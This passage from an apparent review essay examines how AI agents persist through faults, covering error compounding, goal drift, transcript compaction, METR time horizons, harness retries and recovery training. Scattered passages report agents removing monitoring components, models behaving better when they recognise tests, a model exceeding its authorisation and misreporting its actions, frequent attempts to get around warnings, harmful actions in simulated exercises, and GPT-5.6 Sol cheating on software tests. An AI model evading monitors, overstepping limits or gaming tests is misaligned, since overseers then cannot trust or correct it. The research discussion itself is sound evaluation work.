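None of this reveals a tendency to avoid limits, but the experiments weren't well suited to finding one. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, but the agent could reach the goal in these only by going outside the limits. To detect avoidance, a test needs a limit that doesn't hinder the agent's work. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to use paired evaluations, replays from the same point and probes of the models' internal activity. In a useful pair, the tasks would be identical except that the component blocking the agent monitors it in one task and does something unrelated in the other. Over-persistence would be enough to explain the removals if agents removed both components equally often, but not if they removed the monitor more often.

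Even a good test result would need some caution, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in actual use. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did.

### The cost of stopping too soon

Developers can train models to accept failure. Anthropic makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because weak evidence suggested that they made the model lazier. Employees found the resulting version much more usable.

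Anthropic now considers this a mistake, and no longer thinks the tasks were a particular cause of laziness. It trained another version from the same intermediate stage with more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. In a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the later Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these runs, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting their behaviour in ordinary use.

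OpenAI faced a similar choice with GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult, but it fell short on staying within its authorisation and reporting what it had done. More capable models don't always have this problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6.1 Sol was better at coding than GPT-6 Sol and tried to get around warnings less often, at a rate of 23.5 percent, down from 64.4 percent.

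An agent that stops too readily can fail tasks it could have completed within the rules. In ToolMaze, GPT-5.5 missed nearly all the permitted detours. A draft code of conduct that Microsoft published in September 2026 accepts some failures of this kind by requiring its models to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This requirement forbids using the colleague's password but still lets the agent switch to a second public provider. It would have restrained Claude Opus 4.7 less, because that model did not identify its action as breaking a rule.

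OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 Astra relies more on the consequences of an action. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, developers should have the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but ask the user when it is blocked, when the scope changes substantially, or before it does anything irreversible or destructive. An agent following this guidance would have to ask before deleting a user's account, even if it was sure the account belonged to the exercise.

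## Does persistence last through long tasks?

Most fault-injection tests put a single obstacle in a task of at most a few dozen steps, but agents now also work through tasks with hundreds. In tasks that long, small errors accumulate, failed attempts pile up in the transcript, and the user's original instructions may eventually drop out of it.

### How errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the result. It completes a 10-step task 90 percent of the time but a 100-step task only 37 percent of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is 0.37. If the agent also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and the agent completes the 100-step task 90 percent of the time.

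If e is the error rate per step, r the share of errors the agent repairs and n the number of steps, then

chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With an error rate of 1 percent, this gives:

| Steps | No repair | Half of errors repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task an agent can complete at a given accuracy per step. If the agent doesn't repair its errors, the length is H = ln(s)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step and s is the chance of success. An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. It can get this tenfold gain either by making a tenth as many errors or by repairing nine in ten of them.

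Both formulas assume that the error rate stays the same throughout the task. Suppose instead that the first error stays in the transcript even after the agent repairs it, and that its presence raises the error rate from 1 to 7 percent for the rest of the task. An agent that still repairs nine in ten errors would then complete the 100 steps only 75 percent of the time.

### Does a failed attempt spoil the next one?

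The 7 percent is not an arbitrary choice. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, estimates that an agent's error rate per step is 7.1 times higher when a failed attempt stays in its transcript. In Yang's model, an agent makes up to K attempts at a task. The first succeeds with probability p₀ and each later one, which the earlier failure has contaminated, with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is therefore

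1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang used results from Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, which describes tests of the company's coding agent on 500 real software issues. The agent resolved 76.1 percent of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have resolved 98.6 percent within three. To match the actual 81.2 percent, p₁, the chance of success on each later attempt, has to be 11.3 percent. Assuming eight steps per attempt, Yang gets error rates of 3.4 percent per step for the first attempt and 23.9 percent for later ones.

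The 7.1 is the ratio of two inferred rates, and Yang didn't observe individual steps. The assumption of eight steps is a lesser problem, since the ratio would be 3.7 with one step and 7.9 with a hundred. The close fit to the data is weak evidence for the model, because a model with one adjustable number can always be made to match one result.

Contamination may play no part in these results. Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't state that failed attempts stayed in the transcript. The issues that need a second attempt are also harder than average. If the agent could not resolve 19 percent of the issues and had a 94 percent chance of resolving each of the others on each attempt, fresh attempts would produce the same 76.1 percent after one attempt and 81.2 percent after three.

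Yang also reports results for two agents that did start afresh on each attempt, and they fall even further below what would be expected if attempts were independent. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2 percent of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, compared with an expected 86.7 percent. Yang attributes this gap to some tasks being harder than others. The same explanation could account for all of Verdent's smaller gap, so the ratio of 7.1 is weak evidence that failed attempts harm later ones.

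### What happens when a model reads its own mistakes

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary the record of past errors while keeping the task the same. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of keeping a running total. The prompt listed five-letter words with a number for each, and each turn gave the model one word, whose number it had to add to the total. If the total was 30 and "apple" was worth 12, the right answer was 42. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

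Even so, the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first. That corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95 percent per turn, so its accuracy must have fallen after the first turn.

A longer transcript could cause such a decline by itself. To separate the effects of length and errors, the researchers wrote artificial histories with a controlled share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong. Accuracy was highest after a history with no errors and fell steadily as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long, correct history almost perfectly, but errors in the history still lowered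 their accuracy.

Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why those answers did no harm. Deleting the history helped models that don't reason, but asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Earlier errors can mislead reasoning models too. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested 11 of these models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with a failed attempt in the prompt. Their new solutions stayed close to the faulty reasoning, and they usually repeated similar errors even when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect. Performance fell most for small open models, but the leading models of early 2026 also did somewhat worse. The open model GPT-OSS-20B got worse when it repeatedly revised its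 own answer.

The two results are compatible because the old answers serve different purposes. In the running-total task, a model has little need for its answers to earlier turns when it reasons about the current one. It has much more reason to reuse a failed attempt at the same problem, since most of that attempt may be right. When an agent debugs a program, its earlier answers are failed attempts of this kind.

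In *Pigeonholing* (2026), models' accuracy fell by 10 to 42 percent when the conversation contained one earlier mistake, and by 24 to 62 percent when it contained five. More than three-quarters of the wrong choices repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The models also became more confident after seeing the mistaken answers, which is a problem for an agent that uses its confidence to decide whether to check its work.

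One remedy is to start again from a clean transcript, which can work for small coding models. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared fresh attempts with attempts in which the model first saw its failed program. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters also wrote down why the program had failed, it scored 6.1 percentage points lower than with fresh attempts. At 7 billion parameters the two methods tied, but the written reflection used 2.5 times as many tokens. Fresh attempts need some randomness, however. Without it, the model mostly repeats the failure even after it is deleted from the transcript, as in Gumaan's experiment.

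Fresh attempts aren't independent either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models with reasoning switched on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. An agent that restarts after a failure may therefore repeat its mistake, even with no record of it to copy.

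### Running a business for a year

Unlike the running total, a simulated business gives the model feedback on its mistakes, though it can come long after the decisions that caused them. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents operated a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was easy, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs.

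Every model had runs that broke down. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot about orders, and some drifted into loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered. These breakdowns didn't coincide with the transcript exceeding the model's input limit, so a shortage of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, later released a longer and harder version. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it as lasting a simulated year and adding dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. An agent's score is its bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. According to Epoch AI's description, which is undated, even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

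This gap doesn't measure how often agents break down, because an agent could run the machine coherently all year and still earn little if it never negotiates a good price. Andon Labs finds that models have become better at staying coherent over long runs but still lack some of the analytical skills a high score requires.

The balance also doesn't show how an agent handled setbacks. Suppose a supplier fails to deliver in March. One agent finds another supplier within two days, while a second leaves the machine empty for two weeks but sets better prices for the rest of the year. Both could finish with the same balance. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, says more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. It lists successors that simulate a supermarket, a cross-border shop, and up to four online stores with one warehouse. Some of these trace gains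 and losses to particular actions.

An experimenter could isolate recovery by running the same simulated year twice, once with the failed delivery and once without it, and comparing sales in the following weeks. A persistent agent's sales would return to the level of the undisturbed run. The experimenter would need several pairs of runs, because two runs of the same agent also differ by chance.

### Does the agent keep the same goal?

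An agent can correct every failed call and still produce the wrong result if its goal changes during the task. These changes come from text that accumulates in the transcript.

Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, used a simulated stock market to study whether agents keep to an assigned goal over long tasks. The goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the simulation put the agent under pressure to pursue the other. All the agents drifted from their assigned goal to some extent, but they drifted much less when instructed to pursue only that goal and ignore competing ones. In another version, the agent first had to pursue one objective as a step toward the other, and the longer this phase lasted, the more it drifted afterwards.

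Newer models resist this pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with the older GPT-4o-mini for comparison. The agents had to maximise profit for 30 steps while news reports and messages from stakeholders urged them to care about emissions. If S is the money in shares that serve the assigned goal and M the money in shares that don't, drift is

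0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/(total budget)

An agent scores 0 if its whole budget is in the right shares, and 0.2 if 80% of it is. Every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at 0, apart from small fluctuations.

Persistence includes both staying on course and returning to it after drifting. To test the return, the researchers let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then gave its transcript and portfolio to a newer model for ten more. Their score is based on the current portfolio, so the newer model could bring it back to zero by selling the shares that didn't fit the goal.

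Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently corrected drift that was already there. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further off course. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. A model that had not drifted in 30 steps of its own could therefore still fail to correct existing drift, so staying on course for those 30 steps is poor evidence of persistence.

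The models often corrected only part of the error. In one version, the agent had to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then switch to profit. When newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after the switch was due, most put each new quarter's money into profitable shares but kept the old environmental ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. The new purchases reduce the drift but never eliminate it.

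Some apparent drift comes from how the instructions are worded. GPT-5-mini often failed to return fully to the profit goal until the instructions stated explicitly that shares it already held were part of the budget. In another test, the researchers replaced the goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the transcript) after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, influenced more by their own behaviour in those 15 steps than by the new instruction. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to the new goal.

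The longest of these runs had 52 steps, far shorter than a simulated year of business. The takeovers are also a harsher test than ordinary use, where a strong model seldom inherits a weak one's mistakes. Results from a second setting, an emergency room in which the agent ranks patients, suggest that the effect of an inherited transcript depends heavily on the task.

### What a summary leaves out

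In a much longer run, the original instruction may no longer be in the transcript, because compaction has replaced the older text with a summary. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compaction at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones, well before the input limit. On a long task, compaction may therefore happen more than once, so that the agent works from a summary of an earlier summary.

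Compaction could help an agent recover, because it removes failed calls that the model might otherwise copy. It can also remove the record of what the agent has already done. *T1* (2026) describes a training run in which mismatched length settings caused 98.3 percent of attempts to write a full summary to fail, leaving the agents with only a short fragment of their history. They repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30.

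How well an agent continues a long task depends on the summary of its earlier work. *CompactionRL* (2026) kept the same agent, changed only the model that wrote its summaries, and found that the agent's success on coding tasks was sensitive to summary quality. A good summary has to include unresolved errors as well as the goal and the work done so far. Without a record of those errors, an agent may retry an approach that has already failed.

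An agent's goal usually survives when its transcript is summarized. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but a rule that exists only in the transcript is lost once a summary omits it. Suppose a user asks for a share price every morning and tells the agent not to use paid services. After a few summaries, the agent may still know that it has to send a price but not that paid services are off limits. If the free provider then fails, a persistent agent may well buy the price from a paid one. The agent would be breaking an instruction it no longer had, although an observer might blame excessive pursuit of the goal.

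Saving the full transcript to a file before each summary didn't consistently work better than ordinary summaries, possibly because an agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has no reason to look it up. A harness can avoid the problem by copying the user's instructions unchanged at each compaction instead of summarizing them.

Summaries can also add information that wasn't in the original history. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction and found that most include instructions to list decisions and next steps. The resulting summaries mix the summariser's plan with facts that came from tools, and the agent can't tell them apart. If the summariser writes that the next step is to use the second provider's free service, the agent may treat it as a fact that the service is free. Checking such summaries against their source and pruning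 them made GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 succeed more reliably across repeated runs on two sets of office and app tasks.

Summarizing an agent's history can also make it harder for the agent to stop at the right time. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) took points from real runs and sampled 24 possible next actions with the full history, 24 with a summary, and 24 with a history cut to the same length as the summary. The summary's effect was clearest when no more work was needed, where agents with a summary more often kept acting or added unnecessary content instead of finishing. The experiment doesn't fully distinguish between information missing from the summary and poor use of the information it kept.

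*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent can still finish a task after its transcript is compacted partway through. It starts from successful runs on 200 research, coding and office tasks, so a failure after compaction is easier to attribute to the summary. But using only successful runs probably leaves out many of the transcripts that matter most for recovery, the ones full of unresolved errors.

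### What a task horizon measures

Despite these hazards, agents complete much longer tasks than they did a year ago. The best-known evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks and runs each agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can work unattended.

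By the middle of 2026, the estimates had exceeded the range the tests could measure. The estimates in the table are METR's, as reported in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and in two articles from The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | How firm the estimate is |
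|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Well within the range of the tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Upper limit of more than 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Anywhere from 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated |

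Only 5 of the 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few results can change the estimate substantially. The trend is more certain than the individual figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The same analysis found that a systematic error in those completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

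However, increasing the time horizon by the same factor can take different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgment. For example, models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

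A model with an even chance of success on tasks of a given length can consistently complete some of them and consistently fail others. METR runs each task six times, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks. The horizon therefore reflects in large part which tasks a model can do, rather than how long it can work before an error stops it.

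The gap between reliability levels shows a similar pattern. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, its 50 percent horizon would be about three times its 80 percent horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon at 27 minutes, which would put its 50 percent horizon at 84 minutes, but METR's estimate for that was almost five hours. Repairing more errors on long tasks would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of tasks in which some short ones happen to be hard for the model. GPT-5's results make the second explanation more likely.

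Completing a long task doesn't by itself show that an agent recovered from anything. METR notes that agents take fewer actions than people and often write code in one go that a person would write in several rounds. A task that takes an expert eight hours of false starts might take an agent 40 steps without a setback. GPT-5.6 Sol finished some of its tasks through forbidden workarounds, exploiting bugs in the test environment and extracting hidden solutions.

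An agent that rarely errs and one that repairs most of its errors can have the same success rate, even over the same number of steps. An agent that errs on 1 percent of its steps and never repairs an error completes 100 steps 37 percent of the time. So does an agent that errs on 10 percent of its steps and repairs nine in ten of those errors. But the first agent's successful runs contain no errors, while the second agent's contain about nine, each of which it noticed and repaired. Only the second agent shows persistence in the cybernetic sense, and seeing that requires reading its transcripts.

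Tasks that an agent completes only some of the time are the most useful for studying whether persistence lasts. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 METR tasks of more than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least sometimes but only 4 reliably. It was evidently able to do the 10 tasks it solved only sometimes, so comparing its successful and failed runs on them could show whether it met fewer setbacks when it succeeded or recovered from more of them.

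An experimenter could also inject the same fault at different points in a long task, after 5 steps in some runs and after 500 in others, with the same amount of work left to do. An agent whose persistence lasts would recover equally often in both. If it recovered less often after 500 steps, the experimenter could add a third set of runs, with the same work already done but a clean transcript, to test whether the accumulated text caused the drop.

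## Does the correction come from the model or from the software around it?

A clean transcript comes from the harness, so if an agent recovers better with one, part of its recovery comes from software outside the model. A harness can also handle the whole recovery. Suppose the price provider returns "503 Service Temporarily Unavailable" twice and the right price on the third call. With one harness, the model reads each error and calls again. Another harness repeats the call itself and adds only the final result to the transcript, so the model never sees the errors. Both agents email €180 and get the same recovery score.

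Software can also lower a score. Woo and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on the Loud/Quiet tasks under four inference engines, the programs that run a model's weights. The model reached the correct final state in 81 to 85 percent of runs under their own engine, with its error notes switched off, but in only 34 to 41 percent under llama.cpp, vLLM and SGLang. One of these three couldn't parse the model's tool calls, and the other two rejected its conversation history, so many runs ended with an error. The scores alone would have suggested that the model recovered badly. A recovery score therefore primarily measures the model, harness and tools together, and further experiments are needed to find out what each part contributed.

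### Retries that the model never sees

Several agent frameworks include code for handling failed calls. LangChain has a component that retries them, and Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on reflecting. Woo and colleagues surveyed such handlers in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of them.

Li tested fully silent retries in the simulated services. After a timeout, a server error or a rate limit, the harness repeated the call up to three times without telling the model. The table shows how often each required action took effect exactly once in runs with a fault.

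| Model | Model sees the errors | Harness retries silently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 51% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 59% | 48% |

Unlike the stronger models, the silent harness didn't check whether a timed-out action had gone through, so when a confirmation was lost, it repeated the action before anything reached the model. Because the harness decided whether to retry, the choice of model mattered little, and the gap between the best and worst models fell from 20 points to 3. Silent retries did no harm when Li restricted them to rate-limit and 503 errors, where the service had not carried out the request.

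A harness can also weaken a model's judgment. Li built a guard that checks for an earlier success before it allows an identical retry, and tells the model that it does this. The guard can't detect a request that is still in transit. In runs with such requests, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator for help 12 percent of the time without the guard and 3 percent with it, while duplicates rose from 50 percent without the guard to 71 percent with it. The model apparently relied on the guard to catch duplicates that it couldn't detect. But the same guard raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash's overall score from 59 to 76 percent, because that model often didn't check for earlier successes itself.

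### Feedback that lists the alternatives

A harness can instead detect an error and leave the correction to the model. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) studied what feedback such a harness should give the model, using 50 small text-adventure games. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a separate program, the validator, ran the plan and rejected it if it failed. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command was impossible.

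The model had four attempts at each game. Every version of the experiment used the same validator, and only its message changed:

| Message after a rejected plan | Games solved by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games solved by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The original error | 14 | 8 |
| The failed command and its position | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands that were possible at that point, in prose | 35 | 29 |
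| The same information in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of possible commands. When Ray and Goyal kept the original error and raised the step limit from four attempts to eight on 15 of the games, neither model solved any more of them.

The list helped, but Qwen probably also chose sensibly from it. Among games where its first plan failed, Qwen went on to solve 27 of 41 (66 percent) with the labelled list and 6 of 42 with the original error. If exactly one of 12 listed commands were right, a program picking at random without repeats would find it within three retries 25 percent of the time. Qwen's rate with the list was well above that, although some games may have had shorter lists or more than one good command.

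A validator can't help with errors that it doesn't detect. In a small programming experiment, one of Qwen's 15 programs failed the hidden tests, but all 15 passed the one test available to the validator, so the model received no feedback.

Silent tool failures raise the same difficulty. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a monitor that learns from fault-free runs what a tool's results normally look like, for example that a number in them is always positive. When a result breaks a pattern, the monitor leaves the result in place and adds a receipt, which names the broken pattern and lists tools the agent could call next. On 80 of ToolMaze's harder tasks with silent failures, the receipts raised the average success rate of four models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent.

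Here too, the list of tools mattered most. In a later test on other tasks, a receipt without the list worked no better than no receipt, and restoring the list added 11.4 percentage points. Naming the broken pattern made no detectable difference, though the test could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 18 points. The agent had access to the listed tools all along, and the receipt only pointed them out at the right moment. The agent still had to choose what to do next. It switched to a listed substitute after 49 percent of receipts, called some other tool after 34 percent and retried after 14 percent.

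The monitor supplies the missing error signal only for the kinds of fault that its patterns cover. It detected about 46 percent of faults modelled on real incidents, and 22 percent of those hidden in plausible text. On the faults modelled on real incidents, the agents completed no more tasks with the monitor than without it. It also raised some false alarms. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, each with one monitored and one unmonitored run, only the monitored run succeeded in five pairs and only the unmonitored run in another five.

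### Does it help to reflect on a failure?

Developers can also change how the agent works through a task, without giving it new information. In a design called ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and actions. Another design, Reflexion, adds a step in which the model writes about what went wrong.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) compared ReAct and Reflexion agents on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets, using the older models Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. With faults in roughly a sixth of the tool calls, ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. Reflexion agents also made 1.8 extra calls per fault, compared with 1.2 for ReAct agents. If the two designs were equally good, a gap in recovery this large would still appear about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that reflection harms recovery.

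Newer models don't seem to benefit from reflection either. Li inserted a request to reflect after every turn with a tool error, and the share of runs without missing or duplicate actions stayed the same for one model and fell by one to three points for the other three. Five sentences of specific advice about reliability raised the weakest model's score from 59 to 67 percent but changed the two strongest models' scores by at most a point. A request to reflect contains no information about the fault or how to work around it, which may be why it didn't help.

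### Training a model to recover

All of these methods leave the weights alone. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, trained four models on more than 50,000 examples of recovery. They took records of agents using tools, cut each one off at its first failure, and had GPT-5 write a continuation that recovered. The training objective was

L = L(all) + λL(recovery)

where L(all) penalises the model for assigning low probability to the text of the successful examples, L(recovery) does the same for the corrective steps alone, and λ sets how much extra weight those steps get.

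The full system also has a component outside the model's weights. When a call fails, this component finds the most similar case in a bank of about 55 failures and carries out its stored recovery action. One comparison system gave an untrained model similar help by using a second model to detect errors and then offering a list of prepared recovery actions. The results allow a rough comparison of training with outside help.

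| Share of failures recovered from | Untrained, no help | Trained, no help | Untrained, prepared actions | Trained, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 24% | 61% | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38% | 73% | 82% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 49% | 63% | 80% |

Training more than doubled the recovery rate of two of the models, even without the lookup. But in all four cases, an untrained model with prepared actions did better than a trained model on its own. The comparison isn't exact, because the two kinds of help differ and the second model may have contributed to the results. GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results, so the trained models may partly have learned to recover in ways that GPT-5 grades highly.

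Vuddanti and colleagues report that recovery carries over to failures that were not in the bank. However, almost all the percentages in their discussion of unseen errors are identical to those in their main results, so these percentages are weak evidence for that claim.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, instead trained models on their own mistakes, using only 630 training examples. They started with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the others:

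A = (R − μ)/σ

R is the attempt's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If all eight attempts score 0, each reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from them.

Zhang and colleagues' method turns such failures into new training exercises. Another model writes a realistic error message for a failed call, and the training program adds both to the transcript. The model then makes several new attempts from that point. If two out of eight score 1 and the rest score 0, the successes get A = 1.7 and the failures get −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to do what the successful attempts did after the error.

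On a test of multi-turn tool use, the method raised Qwen3-8B's recovery rate by an average of 5.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO, and its overall accuracy from 42.75 to 46.75 percent. Replacing the realistic messages with one generic warning gave 44 percent, so the content of the feedback also mattered during training. In one file-handling task, the original model kept repeating invalid commands, and the model trained with ordinary GRPO invented a parameter. The model trained with the method searched for the missing file and tried again.

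The evidence that the training carries over to new situations is better here. In all five sets of tasks with different tools, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. In one retail setting, for example, it scored 51.3 percent, compared with 39.1 percent. A third training method, however, did best in two of the five sets. These scores measure completed tasks, so some of the gain may come from making fewer errors rather than recovering from them.

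### What does the persisting?

If both training and harness changes improve recovery, it isn't obvious what we should call persistent. One candidate is the model's weights. Philosophers call a tendency that shows itself only under certain conditions a disposition. Sugar in a dry jar is still soluble because of its lasting chemical structure. The weights could likewise be the lasting basis of a disposition to recover. They stay the same between runs, and Zhang and colleagues improved recovery by changing them. The same weights can behave in opposite ways in two harnesses, but that doesn't rule out a disposition, since sugar also dissolves in water but not in oil.

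The silent retry is a harder case for this view. If someone swapped in a different model just before the 503 error, the harness would still repeat the call and get the price. The recovery therefore didn't depend on any disposition that the model's weights support.

Nagel's account, in which the parts of an organised system compensate for each other's changes, suggests that the whole loop of model, harness and tools is what persists. When the service goes down, the retry code responds and the loop stays on course. The parts don't deserve equal credit, though, because the analysis requires a part whose change made up for the disturbance, and here that was the retry code. If the code had stopped after three retries and passed the error to the model, and the model had then called the second provider, both would have compensated in turn. That arrangement resembles Ashby's two loops, with the retry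 code as the fast one and the model as the slow one.

The parts of a loop can also work toward different goals. The retry code stops at any reply that isn't an error, so it would stop whether the price returned was the correct $200 or a wrong $120. In Li's experiment, agents with silent retries completed essentially every task, but half of the faulty runs included a duplicate. The retry code kept trying until it received a confirmation, which worked against the user's goal of sending exactly one email.

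In Daniel McShea's field theory, a goal-directed entity gets its direction from a larger structure around it, called a field. For the bacteria that he and Lee studied, the field would be the chemical in the channel. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, use a helium balloon to show how an entity can be free inside a larger system. Each atom can move anywhere within the balloon, but it goes with the balloon as the balloon drifts around the room. The atoms are free in this relative sense, even if physical laws determine every collision.

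Applied to agents, the theory would treat the model as the entity and the harness, tools and transcript as its surroundings. This fits the silent retry well, because the surroundings get the model past a failure that isn't reported to it. It also fits the lists of alternatives, which steered models toward routes they had been missing. But when Woo and colleagues gave six models the same temporary errors in the same place, one model never retried and Llama-3.1-8B almost always did, a difference that must come mostly from the models.

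It therefore seems best to attribute persistence to the whole loop. Either the harness or the model may be the only part that responds to a failure, and attributing persistence to just the weights or just the surroundings would leave out one of these cases. But calling the loop persistent doesn't tell a developer whether to retrain the model or rewrite the harness.

### Crossing models with harnesses

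The most direct test is to run several models in several harnesses, on the same tasks and with the same faults. Recovery comes mainly from the weights if a model recovers equally well in every harness, and mainly from the harness if every model recovers well in one harness and badly in another.

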